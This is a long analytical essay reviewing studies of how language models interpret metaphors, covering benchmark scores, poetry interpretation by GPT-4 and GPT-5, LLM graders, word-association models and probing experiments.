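Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri also measured how similar the two sentences in each question were. They used edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. A low distance means the sentences share most of their wording. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-72B, with sentence length in tokens.

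| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphors | Accuracy, literal versions | Edit distance, metaphors | Edit distance, literal versions | Sentence length, metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6.1 | 24.2 | 7.3 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12.4 | 35.2 | 9.1 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101.4 | 108.4 | 16.0 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 23.6 | 37.2 | 8.7 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27.3 | 36.3 | 7.0 |

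They conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the scores more than metaphor does. They attribute any apparent emergent ability to understand metaphors to surface features, examples in the prompt and linguistic knowledge.

The table gives some support to the claim about overlap. Qwen did best on the two datasets with the most overlap. Rewriting the sentences increased the edit distance and lowered accuracy in all five datasets, and the two datasets with the largest increases in distance also had the largest drops in accuracy.

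The claim about length has less support. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score, while Meta4XNLI has sentences more than twice as long and a higher score. Meta4XNLI is also an exception to the pattern for overlap, since it has by far the least overlap but a higher score than FLUTE and Fig-QA. (Its edit distance is high partly because its sentences are long, since the measure isn't adjusted for length.) The effect of either feature is hard to isolate with only five datasets, which differ in many other ways.

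### Does overlap give the answer away?

High overlap between an answer and the metaphor makes a question easier only if it helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which it can hardly do in Figurative-NLI. In the question about the man whom the company "released", the right answer has "fired" where the wrong one has "hired". These words differ by one letter, so both answers overlap with the metaphor about equally.

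Stowe and colleagues found that RoBERTa tended to label sentence pairs with high word overlap as entailments whether they were or not. But a model that relied on overlap could not have scored 95% on IMPLI, where the wrong answers share words with the metaphors by design. Overlap may still make a question easier, for people as well as models, by reducing it to the meaning of a single word.

The smaller models' results on Fig-QA are also hard to explain by overlap. Rewriting the metaphors reduced the overlap by the same amount for every model, but all four smaller models did better on the literal versions.

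| Model | Fig-QA, metaphors | Fig-QA, literal versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 85.2% | 80.6% |

The rewriting may have helped the smaller models because they had trouble with the metaphors, which Command R+ had already interpreted for them. The larger models perhaps had less trouble with the metaphors, so they gained little from the rewriting, and its mistakes hurt their performance.

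Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri looked at questions that Qwen2.5-72B was marked right on with the metaphor and wrong on with the literal version. Some of the literal sentences still contained metaphors, and others had changed the meaning. For example, Command R+ rewrote a sentence about Chanel's muse to say that she had worked as a model for the company. The new sentence doesn't imply that she was a muse, so Qwen was right to answer no, but the answer key still listed yes.

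The literal version of the steel trap metaphor was "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", and the question was whether she remembers everything, no matter how insignificant. Qwen said no, which counted as an error. Strictly speaking, Qwen was right again, because someone with an excellent memory can still forget things. Models may read a literal sentence more strictly than a metaphor, and that alone could lower their scores on literal versions.

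The paper doesn't count the errors of each kind, so we don't know how much of the four-point gap comes from faulty rewriting. It also examines only answers that changed from right to wrong. On Fig-QA, Qwen had 193 of these, but its number of correct answers fell by only about 102, so about 91 other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Those 91 would be worth reading, because they may include metaphors that Qwen had misunderstood.

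The wrong answers may be a more serious weakness than overlap. Figurative-NLI's wrong answers include "The moon absorbed back at itself from the lake's surface" and "The smell of smoke took off on the delinquent". Neither is a plausible English sentence, so a model could reject both without reading the metaphors. Showing a model only the answers would test whether it can still beat chance, but Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri do not report such a test. In 2021, Chakrabarty and colleagues tried a simple system that averages representations of the words in each sentence. It scored 54.8% on these metaphors, compared with 88.1% for RoBERTa, so crude vocabulary cues are not enough to do well. However, RoBERTa could have relied on how plausible the answers sounded. Fig-QA is less vulnerable to this problem because each answer is right for one metaphor in the pair.

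The literal versions therefore show that scores depend a good deal on how people constructed the items, so there is reason not to treat 95% as a measure of metaphor understanding in general. They don't show that the models failed to understand the metaphors. "Linguistic knowledge" is also too broad to count as an alternative explanation, because it includes what a model needs to understand a metaphor, such as knowing that a company that "releases" an employee has fired him.

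### What a choice between two answers can show

How much a model must understand to pick the right one of two interpretations depends on the wrong one. For "He hustles like he's a billionaire's son", the choice in Fig-QA is between hustling hard and not hustling at all. Liu and colleagues point out that the sentence could also mean that he makes money through his father's contacts, but the test neither requires nor rewards that reading. A model only has to judge whether the man is hard-working or idle, and as with the crowded gym, a simple association could be enough.

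Guessing also inflates the percentages. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this rough formula, GPT-3's score of 68.41% corresponds to answering 37% of the questions without guessing, GPT-4's 91.27% to 83%, and the volunteers' 94.42% to 89%.

Recognizing an interpretation is also different from producing one. Liu and colleagues had the largest GPT-3 complete some of the test metaphors in its own words, four times each, and judged 50.8% of the completions correct. GPT-3 wrongly explained "His temper was a marshmallow" as meaning that he was very easily angered. For 37.7% of the metaphors, some of the four completions contradicted each other. Still, 50.8% is higher than the 37% that the formula gives for the two-choice test, so the two-choice score may have understated GPT-3's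 ability, likely because the scoring method is biased towards probable answers.

FLUTE shows that scoring only labels can favor the model with worse explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, on ordinary inference questions with explanations. It then labelled 81.8% of FLUTE's metaphor pairs correctly, but when crowd workers rated a sample of its explanations, they judged that the explanation fully justified the label in only 36% of their ratings. Training T5 on FLUTE instead raised that figure to 64%, but the share of correct labels fell to 73.3%.

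That model is old and small, but similar discrepancies appear in recent work. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (October 2026) tested 19 language models and translation systems on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. Success at choosing between two English translations differed from success at producing a good one. The wrong choice was always the literal translation, such as "There is dough in his belly" for an expression that means "He is an evasive person". A model that had never seen the expression could choose correctly just by rejecting the literal translation as odd.

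More varied answer choices make such shortcuts harder. *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (2022) uses four possible paraphrases of each metaphor, ranked by quality. For a metaphor comparing a bagpipe to a newborn baby, the best paraphrase is presumably that bagpipes are loud. The second-best uses a less apt property of babies, that they are delicate. The third is true but irrelevant, that a bagpipe is a musical instrument, and the worst is the opposite of the best, that bagpipes are quiet. To choose the best paraphrase, a model has to judge which property of babies matters, which a choice between "loud" and "quiet" wouldn't test.

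MUNCH questions can include "both" and "neither" as options. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reproduces one about a sentence in which Sartre suggests something "in apocalyptic tones". The model has to decide whether "language", "speeches", both or neither would be a good replacement for "tones". The "neither" option lets a model get credit for rejecting two bad paraphrases. Fig-QA has no "neither" option, so GPT-4 was marked wrong whenever it said that neither interpretation fitted.

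## How well do models interpret newly written or little-known metaphors?

Writing an interpretation is harder than choosing one, because a model can't succeed just by rejecting a bad option. Ichien and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write interpretations in March 2023, first of the 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry and then of eight recent English poems. People who didn't know an AI was involved rated GPT-4's interpretations highly. Later studies used similar tests with unpublished Chinese poems and with GPT-5.

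### The Serbian metaphors

GPT-4 and 39 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, interpreted the same metaphors. Serbian speakers had rated the originals as highly apt, although most of these speakers didn't know the lines well. Each student saw some of the metaphors in their usual order ("Love is radiance") and the rest reversed ("Radiance is love"). GPT-4 interpreted all 110 versions, each in a new chat so that it couldn't learn from earlier items. The instructions asked for an interpretation of an "expression" and didn't mention metaphor.

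The three student judges gave 2 points for an apt interpretation, 1 for an interpretation that gave the target a less fitting property, and 0 for a blank or an answer that made no comparison. GPT-4's average mark was higher than every student's, but a fortieth student of ordinary ability would also come top by luck about one time in 40. GPT-4's lead was only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.045).

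It is hard to tell from the published figures how large the lead was. The analysis expresses it as a coefficient, β, which translates into odds as follows:

(GPT-4's odds of getting above a given mark) / (a typical student's odds) = e<sup>β</sup>

The journal article gives β as 1.94, which would make GPT-4's odds about seven times as high. The preprint and a conference paper, *Interpretation of Novel Literary Metaphors by Humans and GPT-4* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2024), give 0.194, which would make the odds only 1.2 times as high. GPT-4 beat all 39 students, which fits the larger figure better, so 0.194 is probably the misprint.

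Some of the lead comes from answers that got no marks at all. About 22% of the students' marks were 0, compared with 2% of GPT-4's, and Ichien and colleagues explain that GPT-4 always gave an interpretation. Suppose that students and GPT-4 both averaged 1.6 whenever they got any marks. The overall averages would then be

students: 0.78 × 1.6 ≈ 1.25

GPT-4: 0.98 × 1.6 ≈ 1.57

In this example GPT-4 scores clearly higher than the students, although its interpretations are no better than those of students who made a reasonable attempt. Some zeros were presumably real failures to understand, but the students were working through 55 metaphors for course credit, and some may not have tried very hard. Ichien and colleagues include the zeros in their main comparison and report an analysis without them in a supplement.

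### Did the judges reward good writing?

GPT-4 tended to write more than the students, so the researchers asked it for one short sentence. That removed most of the difference in length, but GPT-4 still wrote more fluently than the students. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4 to give answers that people rate highly, so its answers might please judges for reasons that have little to do with metaphor.

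GPT-4 explained "Love is radiance" as "the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives", which mostly replaces one metaphor about light with two others. For "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse", it wrote that a waterfall symbolizes nature's "untamed, powerful energy", where "untamed" repeats the meaning of "wild" and "unbridled". Both answers apply a property of the source to the target, which is what the judges were looking for. A student who wrote "love makes you happy" might well have got a lower mark, despite explaining the metaphor more plainly.

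The judges also agreed less about GPT-4's answers. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 for the students' answers and from 0.11 to 0.30 for GPT-4's. Ichien and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller number of GPT-4 answers, 110 against more than 2,000. But a smaller sample makes kappa less precise, not systematically lower.

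A likelier reason is that GPT-4's answers were all of similar quality. Judges can easily agree that a blank deserves 0, and the students gave many more such answers than GPT-4 did. If so, the marks can separate a decent interpretation from a missing one, but they don't reliably show which of GPT-4's interpretations were best. This makes it harder to tell whether GPT-4 did better on metaphors it might have seen.

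### What the online matches can rule out

Ichien and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing the 19 metaphors whose English wording they had found online with the other 36. Both GPT-4 and the students did better on the 19, and GPT-4's lead did not reliably differ between the two sets. This is evidence against the simplest form of memorization. Most of the students had presumably never seen the pages, so if GPT-4 had relied on remembering the English phrases, its lead should have been smaller on the other 36.

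But 55 metaphors can't rule out a moderate effect. Suppose, with an invented figure, that GPT-4's marks varied from one metaphor to another with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the difference between its matched and unmatched averages would be

0.4 × √(1/19 + 1/36) ≈ 0.11

and the 95% margin of error about 0.22. Memory could therefore have added 0.2 points to GPT-4's marks on the matched metaphors, on a scale that only goes up to 2, and the researchers could easily have missed it.

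The search for matches was also imperfect. If half of the 36 unmatched metaphors were in the training data too, a true advantage of 0.4 points would appear as only 0.2. If GPT-4 had learned from Serbian essays about the poems, those essays would have helped it with both matched and unmatched metaphors, so this comparison would not reveal their effect.

### Reversed metaphors

People often put a reversed metaphor back in its usual order when they interpret it. One answer to "A butterfly is a man" was that a man goes through many phases of growth to reach his full potential, which explains "A man is a butterfly" instead. The students did this for 50% of the reversed metaphors and GPT-4 for 56%, and they tended to restore the same ones. The correlation between GPT-4's choice and the share of students who restored the order was 0.79, which is very high given that GPT-4 gave only one yes-or-no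 result per metaphor.

Ichien and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, the idea that people in a conversation try to communicate effectively. A listener who struggles to interpret "Radiance is love" assumes that the speaker meant something sensible and tries to work out what it was. They think GPT-4 is sensitive to this principle too.

A simpler explanation is that writers describe love as light much more often than they describe light as love. A model trained to predict text may therefore favour a sentence about love, whichever word came first, without inferring what a speaker might have meant. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* found word associations in language models that stayed stable across contexts, and suggests that these may help with conventional metaphors but bias the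 interpretation of new ones.

The high correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, because an order that makes little sense is usually also one that few people write. Both explanations therefore predict that GPT-4 and the students will restore the same metaphors. The students may have relied on familiar associations too. Similar answers can also come from different processes, as Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues caution in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) about ratings of idioms, sarcasm and slang.

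However, familiar associations can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 took "A sad theatre is a cemetery" to mean that a place once full of emotion can become "desolate and lifeless", which applies properties of a cemetery to a theatre. For "A cemetery is a sad theatre", it instead described a stage for the final acts of life. A system that combined the words' associations but ignored their order would have given the same interpretation both times.

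Adding context could separate the two explanations. If a director says "A sad theatre is a cemetery" after playing to an empty house, a cooperative reader has no reason to switch the order. A model that merely followed the more common association might switch it anyway.

### Eight recent poems

The third study used eight poems, each 10 to 29 lines long and too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. Three were by Koon Woon, three by Keith Holyoak (one of the researchers), and one each by Amanda Gorman and Jay Parini. Woon, who is also an editor and publisher, graded GPT-4's interpretations, starting with those of his own poems. He rated the first seven "excellent" and the last "good".

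Woon didn't know that an AI was involved. He found the interpretations correct about themes and their connections but weak on how a poem feels to a reader. He wrote that the interpreter "relies on a formula and perhaps is an AI program" and compared the result to a well-presented meal without much taste.

Woon was well placed to judge the interpretations of his own poems because he knew what he had meant. According to the preprint by Ichien and colleagues, the poets who wrote seven of the eight poems also found GPT-4's interpretations highly accurate. One of these poets, Holyoak, knew that the interpretations came from GPT-4.

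A more serious weakness of the design is that Woon had no interpretations by people to compare with GPT-4's, so nobody knows whether he would have given a good student an "excellent" as well. Some of what GPT-4 wrote was also very general. It said that Holyoak's "A Skimming Stone" uses a stone skipping over water to reflect on life, time and mortality, but a great many poems are about those subjects. The researchers could have checked for this by pairing some interpretations with the wrong poems and seeing whether the grades fell.

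GPT-4's answer to one follow-up question is better evidence. Asked whether the speaker of "A Skimming Stone" was more like the child in the poem or the stone, GPT-4 answered that the speaker begins as the child who watches and becomes the stone. Holyoak, the poet, confirmed that he had intended this shift. The answer depends on how the roles change in this particular poem, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have taken it from a stock interpretation. But this was only one question about one poem, and the poet judged the answer.

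### Forty-eight Chinese poems

*Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Macau, reports the largest test with unpublished poems. Six professional poets each supplied eight recently written poems. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 interpreted all 48, and each poet scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 to 100 in eight respects, including content, imagery and rhetorical techniques.

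For the forty poems in ordinary modern verse, GPT-4's average marks ranged from 76.2 for rhythm to 81.2 for imagery. For the other eight, which draw on classical Chinese literature, they ranged from 73.8 for language to 88.8 for rhetorical techniques. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 matched the poets' intentions in over 73% of cases, but that figure appears to be the lowest average mark, not a share of cases. There is again no human reader for comparison, so it is hard to know how good a mark of 80 is.

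GPT-4 also had to pick the most poetic sentence in each poem, and its choice matched the poet's in 20 of 48 cases. Wang and colleagues call this unsatisfactory, but random choice would do worse. The poems average about 16 lines, so a random line would match only about three times in 48. Even if each poem had only five sentences, a random sentence would match about ten times.

GPT-4 reliably recognized comparisons marked by words such as "like", "as" or "is", but often made mistakes when these words were absent. The Serbian test items all had the form "X is Y", so GPT-4 could use the form to identify the metaphor and its target. A reader of the original poems would have had to work these out.

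In one of the Chinese poems, a drunk man lies at the edge of a road, and the poet compares him to a rock, a stranded fish, and then a fishbone stuck in the road's throat. GPT-4 repeated the fishbone image and sensibly described the man as isolated and lost. But it didn't explain the comparison central to the metaphor, that the man blocks the road as a bone blocks a throat.

GPT-4 also relied on general phrases that would fit almost any modern poem, such as remarks about direct, unembellished language. Woon had noticed something similar in its interpretations of English poems.

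### Can another model do the marking?

Poets are expensive judges, so *Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tried using language models instead to mark GPT-4's interpretations of 40 unpublished poems. The poets' marks are identical to those for the ordinary poems in the other study, so *Poller* tests the language models as graders and is not a second test of GPT-4's interpretations. In one version of the experiment, each model had to play the part of the poet.

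| Who marked the interpretations | Average mark, plain instructions | Average mark, playing the poet |
|---|---|---|
| The poets | 79.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 87.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5 | 89.6 |

With plain instructions, the models gave marks 9 to 14 points too high. The role made two of them more accurate but led the other two to give even higher marks, although Wang and colleagues report that their method could reduce GPT-4 Turbo's average error by 57%. A model that gives overly high marks could still be useful if it ranked interpretations in the same order as the poets did, but these averages can't show whether it does.

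Language models may also have a more specific weakness as graders. *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, by Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg, studied whether models can generate the metaphor ratings that psychologists usually collect from people. The models replicated ratings based on which words occur together, but struggled with how a metaphor's source relates to its target. A grader with that weakness would have trouble applying the marking scheme for the Serbian metaphors.

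### GPT-5 and an unpublished poem

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) gave GPT-5 "The Sifter", a new poem he had written that had never been online. The poem is about an ageing mind that searches its memories as people search the ashes of a burned house. Holyoak printed GPT-5's interpretation and wrote, "I see nothing I would dispute."

The poem explains part of its central metaphor with phrases such as "the cold ashes of memory". It doesn't explain "last year's first snowflake", which is what the searcher is really looking for. GPT-5 took this to mean "the impossibility of recovering pristine, uncorrupted moments of the past", which fits well with Holyoak's description of the snowflake as something beautiful that could not have survived.

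The wording was new to GPT-5, but the link it draws between melted snow and the lost past is old. The fifteenth-century poet François Villon famously asked where the snows of yesteryear had gone. GPT-5 may have applied this familiar link to a new phrase, which would be generalization to new wording but not to a new conceptual mapping.

Holyoak found nothing to dispute in GPT-5's interpretation, but this does not mean that GPT-5 identified everything he had put into the poem. He says that his lines about sea grass have an erotic tinge, while GPT-5 mentioned only "bodily movement" and intimacy there. This is also a single poem, and its author knew that he was assessing an AI.

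### Danish metaphors, colours and invented idioms

Little-known metaphors can be a poor test of generalization if convention fixes their meanings. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors*, Pedersen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) to explain 150 Danish metaphors and idioms, 100 of which had no exact English equivalent. Both models were much more successful at explaining the 50 that also exist in English.

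In Danish, for example, saying that a whole house is sailing (from *sejle*, "to sail") means that it is in chaos. ChatGPT explained the metaphor as steering skilfully through life's difficulties, and Pedersen and colleagues gave this the lowest possible score. The explanation is wrong about Danish usage, but an English speaker who had never heard the expression might guess the same, because sailing suggests control at least as readily as chaos. The mistake shows that ChatGPT didn't know the established meaning, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT couldn't interpret a new metaphor.

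GPT-3.5 had trouble with truly new metaphors in *Statistical or Embodied*, a study that compared how people and GPT interpret metaphors about colour. According to USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, ChatGPT failed more often on new metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". The result is dated, because Stanford (2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) cites a similar weakness in another early test, in which a model interpreted 78% of metaphors correctly but struggled with bodily and sensory aspects of meaning.

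In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a later model, GPT-4o, correctly interpreted new uses of all ten invented idioms. The prompt gave the meaning of each idiom and then a new sentence that used it. For instance, "to send one's LLM" meant that something wasn't worth one's time, and the test sentence was about a bank teller who seemed to have sent their LLM to work.

GPT-4o could not have memorized these idioms, and they would have been just as new to people. But the prompt gave the figurative meaning, so GPT-4o only had to apply it to another situation. That is generalization, but a reader of "A cemetery is a sad theatre" has to work out the meaning first.

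### Interpreting metaphors and writing them

Both Holyoak and the earlier team also had models write poems, with much worse results. According to the preprint by Ichien and colleagues, Woon compared two GPT-4 poems with human poems on the same themes, and his verdict was "scathing". He likened one of GPT-4's poems to "Sunday school joy".

GPT-5 did little better in 2025. Holyoak gave it the line from a television drama that had inspired "The Sifter", and it produced 18 lines of rhyming couplets in under half a minute. Two poetry experts, one of them Woon, read both poems without being told who wrote which. Both correctly identified GPT-5's, and one called it "pretty unoriginal and bland". Two readers who guessed would both be right a quarter of the time, so the experts' reasons are more informative than their success. They cited the varied forms and voices of Holyoak's poem and the conventional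 structure of GPT-5's.

Ichien and colleagues suggest that models may be able to write only variations on metaphors that people have already written. Two weak poems can't establish that, and they don't show that a model can't interpret metaphors. Many readers understand Sylvia Plath but can't write like her, and GPT-5's dull couplets don't make its account of the snowflake less accurate.

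## Could a model read a new metaphor from stored word associations?

A model whose training data contwined neither a metaphor nor an explanation of it may still have learned a lot about how the metaphor's words are used. For example, writers use "tragedy", "silence" and "farewell" when discussing both theatres and cemeteries. From that overlap alone, a model could produce a passable interpretation of "A cemetery is a sad theatre" without reciting one or working out what in a cemetery corresponds to the stage. This is the strongest alternative to both recall and analogy, because it requires neither contaminated training data nor reasoning about relations.

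### Combining the neighbours of two words

Kintsch (2000), in *Metaphor comprehension*, showed that a simple program can interpret metaphors in this way. It represents each word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers calculated from the documents in which the word appears. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

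cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A cosine of 1 means that two word vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means that the words are unrelated. Kintsch's vectors came from about 11 million words of text that an American high school student might read. "Shark" had a cosine of 0.74 with "fins", 0.69 with "fish" and −0.01 with "lawyer". The program had therefore learned no connection between "shark" and "lawyer", even though "my lawyer is a shark" is a conventional metaphor for English speakers. It also couldn't look up an explanation, because it stored only vectors, not sentences.

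Averaging the vectors for "lawyer" and "shark" does not work. The average has a cosine of 0.83 with "shark" and 0.58 with "fish", which makes the lawyer mostly a fish. Kintsch's program, which he calls the predication algorithm, is more selective:

1. Find the 500 words closest to the source, "shark".
2. Among those, pick the five closest to the target, "lawyer".
3. Drop any word whose cosine with either noun is below 0.14, to avoid adding noise.
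4. Average the vectors of "lawyer", "shark" and the words that remain.

All five words passed the threshold in this case, so the result was

v(metaphor) = [v(lawyer) + v(shark) + v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>5</sub>] / 7

This is a vector, not an explanation in English, so Kintsch checked which words it was close to. Compared with the vector for "lawyer" alone, it was about as close to other legal words, slightly closer to words about fish, and much closer to "viciousness".

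The second step contributes most to the result. Glucksberg had listed nine properties of sharks, four of which make sense for a lawyer. The program can separate these four from the other five because the two groups have different average cosines.

| Properties | Cosine with "shark" | Cosine with "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Vicious, predatory, aggressive, tenacious | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Fast swimmer, fish, sharp teeth, leathery skin, gills | 0.28 | 0.01 |

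Gills are typical of sharks but unrelated to lawyers, so the program ignores them. But the four suitable properties also fall below its threshold of 0.14 on average, so it probably reached viciousness through other words.

The result was similar for "that girl is a lollipop", which presumably means that the girl is frivolous. "Lollipop" and "frivolous" had a cosine of only 0.01, but the vector for the whole metaphor had a cosine of 0.16 with "frivolous", because that vector was close to words such as "smiled" and "carnival". The program can therefore link a metaphor to a property that it had not associated with the source word.

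Kintsch tried seven more metaphors, including "the road is a snake" and "my surgeon is a butcher". For each, he chose one word that fitted the metaphor and one that fitted the source but not the metaphor. The program's vector was closer to the first word in six of the seven cases. It failed on "her marriage is an icebox", because the text contained little about iceboxes and did not connect marriage with coldness. Seven metaphors is a small sample, and guessing at random would get at least six right about one time in 16. The comparison with plain averaging is more convincing. The program's average cosines were 0.36 with the fitting words and 0.22 with the others, while plain averaging gave 0.32 and 0.30.

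The program also has serious limits. Kintsch found no clear way to make it reject nonsense, and he accepts that some metaphors, especially literary ones, require analogical reasoning. But the program had no grammar and learned from very little text. Current language models learn from more than a hundred thousand times as much, so they should be able to do at least as well by combining associations, though this doesn't show that they actually work this way.

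The source and target need not have appeared together in the training data, either. McGregor, Agres and colleagues (2019), in *Re-Representing Metaphor*, point out that "cut" and "pollution" might never appear in the same sentence in a collection of text but would still appear near many of the same words. Their program uses those nearby words to predict how metaphorical, meaningful and familiar people will find a phrase, not to interpret it. Still, a search of a model's training data for cemeteries and theatres together could find nothing even though the data contained all the associations the model needed to interpret the metaphor.

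### New wording for an old mapping

If Lakoff and Turner are right that most new metaphors extend old conceptual mappings, the mapping behind a new metaphor can be present in the training data even if a search for the metaphor's words finds nothing.

The wording of an invented sentence such as "Their engagement has been stuck at passport control since March" may be new, but it draws on the familiar comparison of love to a journey.

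A language model could learn much of that mapping from ordinary word use. People write that relationships are at a crossroads, have reached a dead end or are going nowhere. Words for interrupted travel are therefore associated with troubled relationships, and "stuck at passport control" is another phrase for interrupted travel.

This hidden familiarity seems to help people too. Thibodeau and Durgin found that people understand new metaphors more easily after reading related conventional ones. Their first experiment showed no such benefit, which appeared only after they improved their test sentences. A third experiment showed that the conventional metaphors helped only when they used the same mapping as the new one.

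A model can also seem to work out a new analogy when it is reusing a mapping it already knows. If it explains that the passport officer might stand for a disapproving parent, it has matched roles, which takes more than noticing that two groups of words overlap. But it may have learned from other texts that people who block a journey correspond to people who oppose a marriage. An answer like this is evidence that the model found the analogy itself only if both the mapping and the wording are new to it.

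### Trigger words

If models rely on associations, they should make mistakes when the associations suggest a wrong answer. Wachowiak and Gromann (2023), in *Does GPT-3 Grasp Metaphors?*, looked for such mistakes in GPT-3, a long-obsolete model. They gave it a sentence and the metaphor's target, and asked for its source. For "You are wasting my time", with time as the target, "money" or "a resource" would be correct.

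GPT-3's accuracy in English was about 65%. It scored 81% on sentences from Lakoff's list of metaphors but only 54% on sentences from political discourse. Lakoff's list had been public for years, so GPT-3 may have memorized some of it. The political sentences were also longer and harder.

Some of the errors came from what Wachowiak and Gromann call trigger words, which suggest a source but are not part of the metaphor. Given the phrase "the arms race", with competition as the target, GPT-3 answered that competition is war. "Arms" suggests war, but the metaphor is in "race". Similarly, "bullish mindset" led the model to answer "animals".

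Trigger words explained 21% of the errors, and another 27% were wrong sources with no visible trigger. Based on the published percentages, that 21% is 39 errors in 525 sentences, so trigger words visibly misled GPT-3 about 7% of the time. GPT-3 may have relied on associations much more often, because a list of errors leaves out associations that led to the right answer, as the strong association between "wasting" and money could.

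### Word associations that survive a change of context

*Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues, applied three probes to seven newer models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One probe tests whether a model gives the same substitutes for a word with and without its context. The model lists twenty literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, such as "appealed", first without context and then in the sentence "The council appealed by case stated". The researchers also ran the probe in the opposite direction, from literal words to metaphorical ones.

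If the two lists share any word, such as "petitioned", the item gets an anchor score of 1. Otherwise, the score is the cosine between the two most similar words on the lists. Average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model and the direction. Scores were lower for metaphors that people had rated as more novel, but DeepSeek-R1 still scored 1 on over half of these. Ye and colleagues think these stable associations may mislead models on novel metaphors.

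The anchor score is very easy to satisfy, though. With twenty words on each list, one match is enough for full marks. If each word on the first list had an independent 5% chance of appearing on the second, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

A model could replace nearly all its suggestions after reading the sentence and still score 1 most of the time. Ye and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean the model ignored the context, because the context and the usual association may favour the same word. The score also doesn't measure how good the substitutes were. So the probe shows that some associations persist, but not that they cause wrong interpretations.

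Another probe shows what such a mistake might look like, using Fig-QA's pairs of metaphors with opposite meanings. "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" is supposed to mean that the monks were not honourable, but one model wrote that they "had the privilege of legal representation". The word "lawyer" had apparently led the model to a legal meaning.

To find such cases automatically, Ye and colleagues turned each interpretation into a vector and measured its distance from a plane through three reference sentences: the correct interpretation, the correct interpretation of the opposite metaphor, and a literal paraphrase written by a model. The answer about legal representation was 0.79 from its plane, while a good answer about monks with "the honor of a knight" was 0.12 from its plane. A graduate student who rated a sample of interpretations also gave much higher marks to those close to the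 plane.

But the plane passes through the opposite meaning as well as the right one, so an interpretation identical to the opposite reference sentence, that the monks were very honourable, would have a distance of zero and look perfect. The measure can detect an interpretation about the wrong property, but not one that gets the right property backwards.

Ye and colleagues also report a multiple-choice test on which all seven models scored between 46% and 52%, which they call near chance. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", one option meant that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm, and the other three were different ways of saying that it does. A model that recognized that there were only two meanings and chose between them at random would therefore score about 50%.

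That would be a strange result for GPT-4, which scored 91% on the original two-choice version of Fig-QA. In the blanket example, a model could find the answer without reading the metaphor, by picking the odd one out. When models as different as GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama score within six points of each other on such a test, the questions or the scoring may well be flawed. The result is poor evidence that the models could not interpret the metaphors.

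In the last probe, the models had to say whether a sentence contained a metaphor, and every sentence did. Replacing the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated", raised all seven models' scores, from 29% to 46% for DeepSeek-R1 but only slightly for Llama. The models seem to have treated odd grammar as a sign of metaphor. This is a good reason to distrust tests of metaphor detection, but it provides little evidence about how models find a metaphor's meaning.

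### What happens inside the models

Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model if its developer has released its parameters. As the model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can change these activations and see which changes affect the output.

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, studied seven open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first used activation patching. For example, they ran a model on "The wit is dry", saved its activations at one position, and inserted them while it processed "The skin is dry". They then checked whether this made the model more likely to label the second sentence as metaphorical.

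As expected, patching had an effect at the word that differed between the sentences and at the last token before the answer. It also had an effect around the full stop, which is the same in both sentences. The full stop's activations therefore probably carry information the model has gathered from earlier words.

Li and colleagues then calculated the difference between the average activations for metaphorical and literal sentences, and added it to a model's activations:

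h<sub>new</sub> = h + α(μ<sub>metaphorical</sub> − μ<sub>literal</sub>)
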